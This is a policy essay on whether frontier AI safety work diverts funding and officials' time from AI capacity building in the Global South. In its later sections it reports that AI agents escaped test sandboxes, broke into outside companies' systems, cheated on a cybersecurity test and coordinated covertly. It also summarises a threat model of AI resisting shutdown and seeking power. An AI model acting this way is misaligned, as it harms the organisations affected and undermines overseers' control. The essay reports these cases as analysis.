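The Global Fund is the most direct test of whether donors will pay for AI capacity. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members asked Secretary-General Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. His July 2025 report sorted countries into five tiers of "AI maturity". Countries in tier 0 have unreliable internet connections and electricity, little usable data and hardly any experts. Most have no AI strategy either. In 2024, 59% of all UN members and 84% of the least developed countries lacked one.

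Guterres estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. Each would get a national strategy and a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. Grants have to pay for most of this, because returns in such countries are usually too low to attract private investors. A boom in private AI investment will therefore largely fail to reach them, whatever governments do about safety.

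Progress since then has been slow. Guterres later settled on the $3 billion target. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that he promised in July 2026 to present recommendations soon, but the Fund was still a proposal four months later in Bridgetown. The summit's call to action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South, but Xinhua reported no sums. Guterres, the Fund's chief advocate, leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica notes.

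The UN has a smaller pooled fund for digital work, the Digital Cooperation Fund (2026), whose projects include open-source software for public services. But Guterres's advisers concluded in 2024 that no existing global fund had both the scale and the mandate to give every country a minimum level of AI capacity.

Some of the ideas for raising the money look optimistic. One is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion over four years this way, or $750 million a year, would require transactions worth $1.5 trillion a year at the higher rate and $7.5 trillion at the lower. Guterres's model is the charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge raised just over $2.5 billion between 2006 and 2025, or about $130 million a year, and he is hoping for almost six times as much a year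 from voluntary donations.

Frontier risk is hard to blame for the missing pledges. The Fund had a costed plan a year before the AI break-ins of July 2026. During that year, India hosted a summit that did not put catastrophic risk first, yet governments made no publicly known pledges. If safety had been the obstacle, donors would likely have come forward then.

### Where the money would have gone instead

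Frontier-risk work diverts money or staff from capacity building only if they would probably have gone to capacity building had the frontier-risk work not existed. One budget growing while the other stays small is not enough to show this. Whether diversion occurs differs from funder to funder.

DSIT funds the British institute from a research budget of £58.5 billion over four years, of which the institute receives £240 million, or 0.4%. If ministers closed it, the money would most likely stay in British science. DSIT plans to move funds from disappointing programmes to those expected to produce growth, and hopes to find more for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk research. DSIT's research money is not completely separate from aid, since some of it counts as aid, but the obvious competitors for the institute's £60 million a year are British universities and laboratories.

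The same ministry also funds AI capacity within Britain. According to its annual report for 2025/26, DSIT set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million in funding, more than twice what it planned to give the safety institute over four years. In October 2026 the Treasury promised another £60 million for investment in British AI companies. Safety work has evidently not stopped the British government from spending on capacity at home, but the government has given other things priority over capacity abroad.

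For fiscal 2027, the White House asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, while cutting $115 million from NIST's laboratory programmes and ending funding for a $175 million scheme that helps American manufacturers. The House of Representatives' version of the budget keeps the manufacturing scheme. Even if CAISI's extra $17 million came directly from these programmes, it would be American laboratories and manufacturers that lost the money.

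CAISI's budget pays for more than safety work. Gates and Szakal say the increase would support the "global adoption of American AI" and US dominance over foreign competitors, as well as tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Some of the money would therefore help spread AI abroad, though on American terms.

A critic could fairly reply that departmental budgets are only a matter of accounting, because all the money comes from one treasury. But then a pound spent on AI safety competes with pensions, hospitals and roads as much as with aid. British public spending is roughly 45% of national income, and the government's target for aid is 0.3%. If the Treasury saved a pound on AI safety and spent it in the usual proportions, less than a penny would go to aid, and only a fraction of that would go to AI capacity.

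The AI security measures Britain announced in October 2026, including the biosecurity and cyber programmes, add up to £415 million. The Center for Global Development's *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* calculates that Britain will fall £412 million short of its aid target in 2027. These sums are unrelated, although they are nearly equal. Keir Starmer's government announced in February 2025 that it would lower the aid target to pay for defence. The Treasury justified the AI package mainly on security grounds, and ministers worried about cyberattacks probably would not have spent the same money on development projects such as broadband in Malawi.

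### The cuts to aid

Aid agencies are the funders most likely to pay for AI capacity in poor countries, and their budgets have fallen sharply for reasons other than frontier-risk work. Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual fall on record. OECD (2026) later put the fall at 23.3%. At 2025 prices, donors gave about $52 billion less than the year before. IISD, a sustainable development institute, reports that the United States accounted for three quarters of the drop after cutting its own aid by 56.9%. The combined yearly budgets of the British and American safety institutes equal about 0.2% of the $52 billion.

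Britain's retreat also began well before any country had an AI safety institute. Hill (2026), in *Little Britain or Great Britain?*, traces it to the turmoil after the 2016 Brexit referendum and the abolition of the Department for International Development in 2020. The latest plans would cut the Foreign Office's aid by a third in real terms over three years, with sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia losing the most. For a Zambian ministry that wants help with its data systems, these cuts matter far more than what governments spend on testing frontier models.

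Frontier-risk work could still divert money from aid in future. A donor under pressure might count the cost of a testing laboratory in its own capital as aid to developing countries, or tell its aid agency to pay for one. None of the budgets described here shows such a transfer, or one in the opposite direction.

### Foundations and companies

The argument is most plausible for philanthropies that fund both causes. Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports work on both catastrophic AI risk and global health. If such a funder divides one pot of money among its causes, a larger grant for AI safety can mean a smaller grant for something else. The link is weaker if the funder sets a budget for each cause in advance, or if its donors give only because they fear AI. Published grants don't show whether this happens, because they don't record what the funder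 would have supported instead.

But "something else" may well be malaria treatment rather than computing power or training in machine learning. Poor countries would then be worse off, but not through the loss of AI capacity claimed in the diversion argument. Funding AI capacity can also take money from ordinary aid. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) warns funders not to favour AI projects for their novelty, and advises them to pay for the staff and infrastructure that make the tools usable.

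Rethink Priorities also wants development funders to support research that connects their field with AI policy, and to give more attention to poorer countries' capacity to regulate. A foundation that followed this advice would find it hard to classify some grants as either frontier-risk work or capacity building. For example, a grant might pay for an African regulator's first AI specialist, who could work on both surveillance and dangerous model releases.

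Companies can often support both frontier-risk work and capacity building. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits, which let researchers use their models without paying. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and giving them to the laboratory does not stop it from also giving them to universities in Nairobi unless it is short of computing power. A safety researcher who left a frontier company would also be more likely to take another industry job than a post in a developing country's civil service.

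### Officials' time

Staff time is much harder to replace than money. A foreign ministry can accept a grant, but it can't quickly hire a diplomat who understands AI, knows the UN's procedures and can speak for the government. In some small states, a handful of people may cover every AI negotiation along with cybercrime, telecoms and trade.

If each international AI forum takes 15 working days of one official's time, including preparation, travel and the report to ministers, six forums take 90 days. With each official working 220 days a year, that is about 1% of staff time in a ministry with 40 officials on the subject and about 20% in a ministry with two. These numbers are illustrative, but even if each forum took half as long, the smaller ministry would lose about a tenth of its officials' time.

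Governments had many AI meetings to attend in 2026. Within roughly six weeks that summer, G7 leaders met the heads of frontier AI companies in France and the UN held its Geneva dialogue (Brookings, 2026). In September, according to the Center on International Cooperation, governments were working on AI in coalitions of like-minded states, in talks between the United States and China, and through the UN. The November meetings in Paris and Bridgetown followed. Narayanan and Danish (2026), in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, want these processes to fit together better and to include the Global South fairly. A country that isn't invited to a coalition's talks doesn't have to spend time on them, but it has less chance to influence the result.

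Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva were new to discussions on AI, which is the best-known evidence of how unequal participation has been. Brookings says the meeting brought together all 193 UN members, so by his count at most 82 had any earlier experience. He presumably meant meetings devoted to AI, because every member has a seat in the General Assembly, which adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024.

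Attendance is also a poor measure of influence. Each of the 111 countries counts once, whether it sent one junior diplomat for a morning or a team of engineers and lawyers. The United Nations offered support for participants and invited written submissions before the dialogue, which may have helped some governments to attend. But Guterres's scheme treats the ability to take an effective part in international discussions on AI as a feature of tier 1, so by that standard many tier 0 countries attended the Geneva dialogue without the staff to participate effectively.

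Besides safety forums, the New Delhi summit took up these officials' time, and the Global Fund would too. Guterres suggested that the fund could release money as countries met agreed targets, with technical experts judging their proposals. That is a sensible way to prevent waste, but somebody in each ministry would have to write the proposals and report on the results. He also warned that a growing number of AI funds could duplicate one another's administration. Applying separately to five donors might take a small ministry more time than a safety summit.

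Organisers can reduce the money and staff time that a summit takes. Global Issues reported that the organisers of the Bridgetown summit allowed people to take part remotely and planned a roundtable on access, inclusion and languages alongside the discussion of risk. An official could therefore deal with both agendas in one meeting. The summit was also not meant to produce a negotiated text, which spares delegates weeks of drafting but gives a small state fewer results to report at home.

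### When a safety post builds capacity

Defenders of the safety agenda can reasonably answer the complaint about staff by pointing out that safety posts, such as those on computer security response teams, can serve both agendas. Gill observed before the Bridgetown summit that many countries can neither test models made elsewhere nor prepare for AI-related security breaches. Guterres includes officials who can write sound laws and regulations in his list of what basic AI capacity makes possible.

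Whether a safety post builds capacity depends mostly on the person's daily work. A specialist who checks the model in a hospital's booking system and investigates cyberattacks on the tax office serves the country every week, and would also be useful if a frontier model caused serious trouble. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* gives another example: tests written with native speakers show how an AI system performs in a country's own languages, and can guide decisions to buy or restrict the system. By contrast, an official who spends the year commenting on thresholds for models that the country can't obtain or inspect may learn a great deal, but adds little to the country's ability to use or govern AI.

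It also matters where the person came from. If a donor pays for a new post and a local university trains someone to fill it, the country gains a specialist. But if a ministry moves its only machine-learning expert from the health service to safety work, the health service loses that expertise. The country also loses the benefit when the trained person leaves. Rethink Priorities notes that many African countries already lose large shares of their graduates to emigration, and experience with frontier models is likely to attract employers in London or San Francisco. A training scheme that pays for courses but not for a lasting job at home could supply staff to the rich countries that designed it.

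## Which harms safety tests leave out

Frontier-risk work could set back development even if it takes no money from other budgets. A safety institute has to decide what to test for, and its choice influences what other people mean by "safe". If it tests only for help with weapons and loss of human control, governments don't learn whether the same model misreads a benefit claim written in Hausa. Officials who worry about benefit claims then have no evidence to show a minister, so the next round of tests changes little.

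*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) makes the most specific version of the diversion argument, and budget figures can't answer it. Liz Orembo, who works for the policy research group Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, wrote it after the UN's Geneva dialogue in July. She writes that the safety session there dealt with making national frameworks compatible, not with what "safety" should cover. A delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. Costa Rica's science minister observed that concentrating AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks.

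### Model risk and deployment risk

Orembo calls concern about frontier models legitimate, but thinks that international safety work mostly measures model risks, such as deception, autonomous action and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Deployment risks depend on where and how people use a system. Her examples are a credit-scoring system that quietly excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens can't meaningfully refuse, an automated welfare system with no appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in an untested language.

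She also argues that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still cause harm elsewhere, because the people and institutions around it are different. Applied to the translation model, the argument runs as follows:

1. A safety institute tests a new general-purpose model, mostly in English, for dangerous capabilities. The model passes, and the result is correct.
2. A company builds a medical translation tool on the model. A hospital buys the tool for patients whose language neither the institute nor the company has tested.
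3. A nurse types a message about the antibiotics in a patient's drip, and the tool produces a fluent sentence about insecticides. The nurse can't read it, and the patient may refuse treatment.
4. The clinic has nowhere to report the error. The developer and the institute never hear of it, and the next version of the model passes the same tests.

The hospital is invented, but the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites the mistranslation as a real error in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation also turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. The Panel does not name the systems that made these mistakes, so the latest frontier models may do better.

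Orembo counts language failures as deployment risk, but this one would have been just as visible in a laboratory. A Tigrinya speaker in London would have got the same sentence about insecticides, but nobody had asked a Tigrinya speaker to check it. Wider testing can catch bad translations, but it can't give a welfare claimant a right of appeal or fix an identity scheme that people can't refuse, which would be just as coercive with a flawless model.

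The second step is the weakest part of the case against safety institutes. Orembo writes of systems "certified as safe" in one part of the world, but she names no hospital or ministry that bought a faulty system because it had passed a frontier test. Buyers also have little certification to misread. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developers largely design the safety tests themselves, and government experts mostly see the data that companies choose to share. The more common problem is probably that a buyer has no relevant test result at all. Safety institutes did not create that gap, although they could help fill it.

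### When disclosure has no consequences

Many safety rules rely on disclosure. A company publishes a transparency report or makes a voluntary commitment, and other people hold it to what it has written. Suppose a lender reports that its scoring model rejects most applicants without payslips. In a country with strong institutions, a journalist may write about the figure, a data protection authority may investigate, and a court may order the lender to reconsider the applications. In a country where none of them can act, people without payslips, such as market traders, still can't borrow after the report is published.

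Orembo argues that safety proposals often take such institutions for granted, along with reliable electricity and formal jobs that generate records. She claims only that institutions in rich countries more often impose consequences after a disclosure, not that they are perfect.

Her point applies more to deployment risk than to model risk. If a lender in Nairobi misuses a credit score, the borrower depends on Kenyan institutions. But if an American developer breaks a promise to test for biological dangers, the courts and regulators with power over it are mostly American, so even excellent Kenyan courts could do little.

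Local institutions also help explain why some AI projects succeed. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes the benefit partly to an existing care network, which made sure patients received follow-up treatment.

There is less evidence showing which safety rules work, and where. The Panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Orembo's claim about disclosure is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing the same rule in countries with strong institutions and countries with weak ones.

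### What the UN's scientists found

The Panel has 40 members from around the world. They reviewed existing research for the preliminary report of July 2026 and ran no tests of their own. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations.

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise current models for only a small fraction of them. Even models built on dozens of languages perform well in only a few, and recent studies indicate that the gap is not narrowing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that more than 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations they need for meaningful inclusion in AI systems, so a lack of data is a poor reason to neglect them.

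Speakers of neglected languages may also pay more for a worse service. Companies usually charge by the token, a small unit of text, and many of these languages need more tokens than English to express the same content, as Tech Policy Press' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* explains. The extra tokens make a model slower and more expensive to use, and a test of dangerous capabilities would not reveal either problem.

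The Panel judges the Global South to be disproportionately exposed to AI's risks. Its countries rely on foreign software and have limited means to contain damage, and gaps in local data make AI systems perform worse there. These are good reasons to expect more harm, but the Panel does not compare actual rates of harm in rich and poor countries. That comparison would be difficult because most research on AI's effects comes from high-income, English-language settings. Given this shortage of evidence, which Costa Rica's minister predicted, nobody can say how large the unmeasured harms are, or whether they are larger than those that safety institutes measure.

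The Panel's position on method is close to Orembo's. It says that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, its users and their surroundings. As one example of what local adaptation can achieve, it cites an assistant in a national health app that was right in 93% of first-line patient assessments, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. If both figures come from similar patients, the local system made errors about half as often.

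The Panel's November brief on capacity building turns this into advice. Countries can adapt openly available models to their own languages at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Data is the investment countries can reuse most, but it currently attracts the least money. The brief also calls for effective guardrails on frontier models before and during deployment, so it does not present local adaptation as a substitute for frontier safety.

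### Tests in ten languages

Safety institutes have paid some attention to language. Several of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In early 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Kenya was the only African participant.

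*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the testing worked. The testers began with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Some were harmless, to imitate ordinary use. People and software translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. The testers gave the prompts to two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers checked its judgments.

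Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. The model used as a judge was useful for a first pass but needed human supervision, especially where the harm was subtle.

These results are only indicative because the report used a single run for each language, most languages had few reviewers, and both models are now old. Translated prompts also carry English assumptions, and Vij and colleagues concluded that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. Civil society groups made a related complaint to the UN that tests designed for English may miss failures in other settings, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity*.

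The network went on to test AI agents in several languages. The tasks covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The UK AI Security Institute reports that agents working in English behaved safely in about 40% of tests, only marginally more often than in other languages. In its best language, one model behaved safely in about 57% of tests and the other in about 35%. For a few combinations of model and risk, the rate reached 60–70%, compared with about 99% for the best combinations in the earlier exercise. The two exercises used different models and data, so the comparison is rough, but the change from conversation to action seems to have mattered more than the change of language.

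Another Singaporean project tested for harms closer to those Orembo describes. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get language models to produce stereotypes in regional languages, and they succeeded more than 1,000 times. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes the project, which exposed geographic, ethnic and gender biases that particular communities face. The count shows that such biases are easy to find, but without the number of failed attempts, it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

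None of these exercises was designed to catch the insecticide error. In the ten-language exercise, reviewers accepted an answer if it was relevant and did not enable harm, and they did not check medical translations for accuracy. Kiswahili was the only language of African origin among the ten. So far, the institutes have added languages to their tests faster than kinds of harm. Signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognised the need for tests in under-represented languages and cultural settings, and such tests could eventually cover more languages and more kinds of harm.

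### Whether institutes can divide the work

Defenders of the safety institutes can reasonably reply that few countries have the specialist biologists and secure facilities needed to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It also makes little sense for every country to repeat the test. A model that could help start a pandemic endangers Nigeria whether or not Nigerian scientists have tested it, and Nigeria benefits if the developer fixes the problem after a test in London. But only Hausa speakers can properly judge a translation into Hausa. A few institutes could therefore concentrate on catastrophic capabilities while others specialise in local use.

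Local testing is also feasible for institutions that could never run a weapons laboratory. In the ten-language exercise, two models answered 699 prompts, producing about 1,400 answers per language. At two minutes per answer, a native speaker could review all the answers in one language in about 47 hours.

Testers who know their own country's languages and conditions can improve the assessment of catastrophic risk as well as of everyday failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that tests for catastrophic misuse are mostly in English, although relevant technical knowledge also exists in other languages. An English-only test may therefore understate what a model can do. The consequences of the same answer can also depend on a country's laws and institutions.

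Few people can do this work, because it requires both native fluency and expertise in biology, chemistry, nuclear science or computer security. The Forum sees safety institutes as natural partners for finding them. It also warns that export controls may limit who in other countries can see the test materials. For example, a Kenyan biologist well suited to writing a test in Kiswahili might have no legal way to read the existing English one.

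Dividing the work is also fair only if both halves get done. Britain and the United States already pay for frontier testing, while the proposed Global Fund, which might support local testing, has no publicly known pledges. If governments then base international safety standards only on the testing they have funded, Orembo's complaint will still be valid, even if the division seemed sensible at first.

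### A regional institute for Africa

Orembo wants African institutions to produce their own evidence on safety. She welcomes Kenya's membership of the network and Kenya's regulatory sandbox, in which the Communications Authority supervises emerging AI applications, but says both need more technical capacity. Few of Africa's 54 countries could set up a sophisticated testing body alone, so she proposes a regional safety institute that would work through the African Union, pool scarce experts and build on the Union's data framework and AI strategy. Civil society groups would take part because they often encounter harms before these appear in official reports.

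The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also suggests that national and regional safety institutes could help build capacity. A regional institute would suit Africa because many of its languages cross borders. A good set of medical questions in Kiswahili, for example, would be useful in both Kenya and Tanzania. The institute could start without special permission from developers by downloading open-weight models, as the network's testers did, and testing commercial products as a customer would. Access to frontier models before release would be harder to get because it depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies.

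Such an institute would serve both agendas. Health ministries could compare products before buying them, and local firms could see where a model needs adapting. If the testers reported a gap in a model's safeguards, the developer could close it for every user.

Test data, however, is harder to reuse than the Panel's advice on data might suggest. A firm that trains a model on the institute's questions will get a good score whether or not the model has improved, so the institute would have to keep some questions secret. It would also need methods that others can follow. A speaker at a UN meeting warned, according to the transcript, that respect for national context must not excuse systems that cannot "compare evidence". If testers in Nairobi and Singapore define an acceptable answer differently, neither group can learn much from the other's results.

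The institute could not enforce its findings. If it showed that a welfare system wrongly rejects rural claimants, a national regulator or court would still have to act. Unless African governments also strengthened those bodies, the institute's reports, however accurate, would have as little effect as the transparency reports that Orembo criticises.

Local testing would also do little about the most serious frontier risks. It can make some misuse harder by exposing weak safeguards, but it does not give anyone the power to stop a developer from training a more dangerous model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes two technical problems that testing in more languages would not solve. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and leading models are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. The agents that hacked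 Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out of OpenAI's testing environments. A regional institute that examines deployed products in Africa would have had no reason or right to inspect those environments.

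## The argument that safety must come before shared benefits

Many advocates of the safety agenda argue that development depends on safety, so a government that neglects safety for the sake of growth may lose both. Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) make this case most directly in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* ("Global Majority" is another name for the Global South). They call the choice between safety and innovation a "false dichotomy" and describe spending on safety as an investment in long-term development.

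People often run together three separate claims when they argue this way:

- A catastrophe would destroy AI's benefits everywhere, including in countries that had no part in causing it.
- Countries with weak infrastructure would suffer most when AI systems fail or criminals misuse them.
- People and firms adopt only technology they trust, and safety measures create that trust.

These claims justify different spending. The danger of a global catastrophe is a reason to control the few companies that build frontier models, while weak infrastructure is a reason to hire security engineers in Freetown or Dhaka. Wiaterek and Perlo treat AI safety and AI security as one subject. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) defines safety to cover harms ranging from catastrophic misuse to bias and lost jobs. With a definition that broad,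 evidence for ordinary security measures, such as better passwords at a bank, can seem to support measures against catastrophe, such as a treaty on superintelligence.

### A catastrophe would destroy the benefits everywhere

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, explain how a catastrophe could happen by accident. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people. Their argument has four steps:

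1. Such systems will pursue long-term goals with little or no human supervision.
2. Developers can't reliably give them the right goals. A written rule for rewarding good behaviour may have loopholes, and human raters sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake.
3. A system with a faulty goal has reason to avoid shutdown, acquire resources and eventually seek power, because these help with almost any goal.
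4. A capable enough system could succeed, and the result could be mass death or even human extinction.

They add that mass deaths in the Global South would be particularly unjust if caused by a technology that richer countries had built mainly for their own benefit.

If these steps are right, safety is necessary for shared benefits, because nobody can benefit from AI after extinction. But that alone doesn't make it the first priority. In the opening budget model, the expected benefit is the chance of escaping catastrophe multiplied by capacity, so it is zero if either is zero. Since capacity depends on electricity, electricity is a precondition for AI's benefits in the same sense as safety.

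Putting safety before benefits could mean delaying AI until it is safer. Suppose a country would gain equally from AI in each of the next 30 years, and a two-year pause would eliminate two years of those gains. The pause is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than about 7% in relative terms, for example from 50% to above 53.6%. The required improvement is larger if countries that fall behind can't catch up.

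It could also mean making models safe before sharing them with poorer countries, but this is harder to justify on these grounds. Companies in California will train their next models whether or not Malawian farmers use the current ones, so keeping a crop-advice app from those farmers would not prevent a laboratory accident. The risk of accidents is mainly a reason for caution in building more dangerous models. Wider access to a powerful model does increase the risk of misuse, because it gives more people the chance to do harm with it.

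### What the break-ins of 2026 add

In 2024, Abungu and colleagues could cite only small examples of misbehaviour, such as an AI system that won a game by exploiting glitches. Two years later, models being tested had entered real organisations' computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and had used an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge.

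OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April, three months before the company discovered them. The two organisations Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the incidents either.

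Meta and Google had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes those at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors that left models connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agent got out on its own through an unknown software flaw. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). In a separate British government test, the testers deliberately connected a Claude model to the internet, where it took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

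These incidents strengthen one part of the catastrophe claim, that a country can't avoid this kind of danger by declining to use AI. The affected organisations had not agreed to take part in any test, and Anthropic's models reached them through a mistake made elsewhere.

The incidents are weaker evidence that AI could destroy the benefits everywhere. In the most serious of Anthropic's three cases, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own; they were carrying out their assigned task, mostly in the belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. But Anthropic later judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This failure is worrying, but far from the power-seeking in the third step of the argument.

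Some of the remedies are also cheap. Anthropic thinks that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the tests as they ran, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In the budget model, a little safety spending in the right place may therefore reduce the risk considerably. In these cases, that place was with the developers and the contractors who ran their tests, and a ministry in Lilongwe has no control over either.

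### Countries with weak infrastructure would suffer most

The best-known evidence on vulnerability is a comparison, cited by Gill in Global Issues, of incident response teams in high-income and low-income countries. These teams of specialists contain cyberattacks and restore services. Gill's source, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), counts more than 500 teams in high-income countries, but for low-income countries it counts the countries with a team that belongs to FIRST, the leading international association of such teams. Only six do, and each may have more than one team.

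The ratio of 500 to six overstates the gap, because only about 25 countries count as low-income and many of the teams in rich countries probably protect a single company. FIRST's 820 members include teams from Google, Airbus and Samsung, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026).

The share of countries with any working team is more informative. World Bank experts put it at only 20% of low-income countries, Biometric Update reports. The World Bank (2025) found that 5 of 22 countries in Western and Central Africa and 10 of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa had operational teams in 2024. More than two thirds of the countries in these two groups therefore had no operational team to coordinate a national response.

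A cyberattack can cost a country a great deal if its defences are poor. Wiaterek and colleagues cite the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, in which criminals locked the computers of more than 20 government agencies. The attack cost the country about 2.4% of its annual economic output, even though the criminals didn't have today's AI models. AI can now cut the time needed to find and exploit a software flaw from days to minutes. According to the World Bank, hackers used Claude against government agencies in Mexico in December 2025 and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

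But weak defences matter less where there is little to attack. Ransomware can't shut down a clinic that keeps its records on paper, so the poorest countries may lose less to cyberattacks today than richer countries with better protection. Their exposure will grow as they put tax records, payments and hospitals online. A report described by MEA Tech Watch forecasts rising losses in low- and middle-income countries for this reason. The vulnerability claim therefore gets stronger as these countries develop. It is a reason to build defences alongside digital services, but not to delay those services until the defences are perfect.

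Abungu and colleagues have a much broader view of vulnerability. Besides mass death, they list five dangers to the Global South: economic decline, deadlier armed conflict, more durable dictatorships, manipulation, and the further subordination of local cultures. They argue that many countries there have weak courts and regulators, recent experience of repression, and economies that depend on cheap labour.

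Most of these dangers come from AI that works as its owner intends. A model that never disobeys an instruction can still help a police force track journalists, or allow an American company to close a call centre in Manila. Tests for loss of control would not prevent either outcome. The evidence on jobs is mixed. The World Bank (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. Abungu and colleagues are more worried about lost exports, which could hurt a country that depends on outsourced work even if few of its jobs are at risk. The remedies for surveillance and lost work are courts, privacy laws and support for workers, which belong to the development agenda at least as much as to frontier safety.

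### People and firms adopt only what they trust

Wiaterek and colleagues support the trust claim by citing M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people send money by mobile phone. They argue that its security and institutional backing reassured users, and that similar safeguards could speed up the adoption of AI. However, M-PESA also offered a cheap way to send money to people whom banks had largely ignored, and many of them might have accepted a good deal of risk to get it.

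Surveys suggest that a lack of trust is a smaller obstacle in poorer countries than in rich ones. The World Bank cites a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which only 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought these systems needed more regulation. People in developing countries were generally more trusting than those in high-income countries. An earlier study cited by Abungu and colleagues found more trust in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in the Global North. In Brazil, people's trust in AI was well above their understanding of it.

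Abungu and colleagues think this trust comes from the benefits people expect, and note that even people who fear some of the risks share it. If so, people can adopt AI well before it is safe. Businesses give the World Bank other reasons for not using AI, mainly lack of knowledge and high costs. Governments in developing countries mostly mention skills, internet connections and data.

Evidence from public agencies supports the trust claim somewhat better. About 43% of the officials surveyed in low- and lower-middle-income economies said that missing policies, guidelines or standards limited their government's use of AI. The sample covered only 24 such economies, but the result makes sense because an official who buys a faulty system may have to answer for it, and clear rules make the decision less risky.

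Wiaterek and colleagues treat the high level of trust as an asset that better safeguards can build on, while Abungu and colleagues treat it as a weakness because people who trust an AI system are easier to manipulate. The second view gives the stronger argument for safety. People who already trust a chatbot need protection from misplaced confidence, and a campaign to make them more confident could do harm.

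The World Bank also argues that visible failures destroy trust much faster than successes build it, so a disaster after rapid adoption could hold a country back for years. Its example is the Netherlands, where the government resigned after an automated system contributed to false accusations of child-benefit fraud against 26,000 parents. But we can't tell from the scandal whether Dutch people then used less AI, and it wasn't a failure of frontier safety. The parents needed a fair hearing. Similarly, a farmer's trust in a crop-advice app depends more on whether it saves her maize than on whether the underlying model passed a bioweapons test.

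### A nuclear plant that never operated

Wiaterek and colleagues also compare AI with nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Its programmes for countries acquiring the technology combine safety standards with staff training and infrastructure building. Wiaterek and colleagues contrast this approach with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, to illustrate what can happen when planners ignore local risks such as a shortage of engineers or environmental hazards.

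President Ferdinand Marcos had the plant built in a region with volcanoes and earthquakes, and critics alleged that the contract was corrupt and the site was dangerous. In 1986 Marcos fell from power, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the new government decided not to open the plant. Safety was one of several reasons, and we can't separate their effects from a single case.

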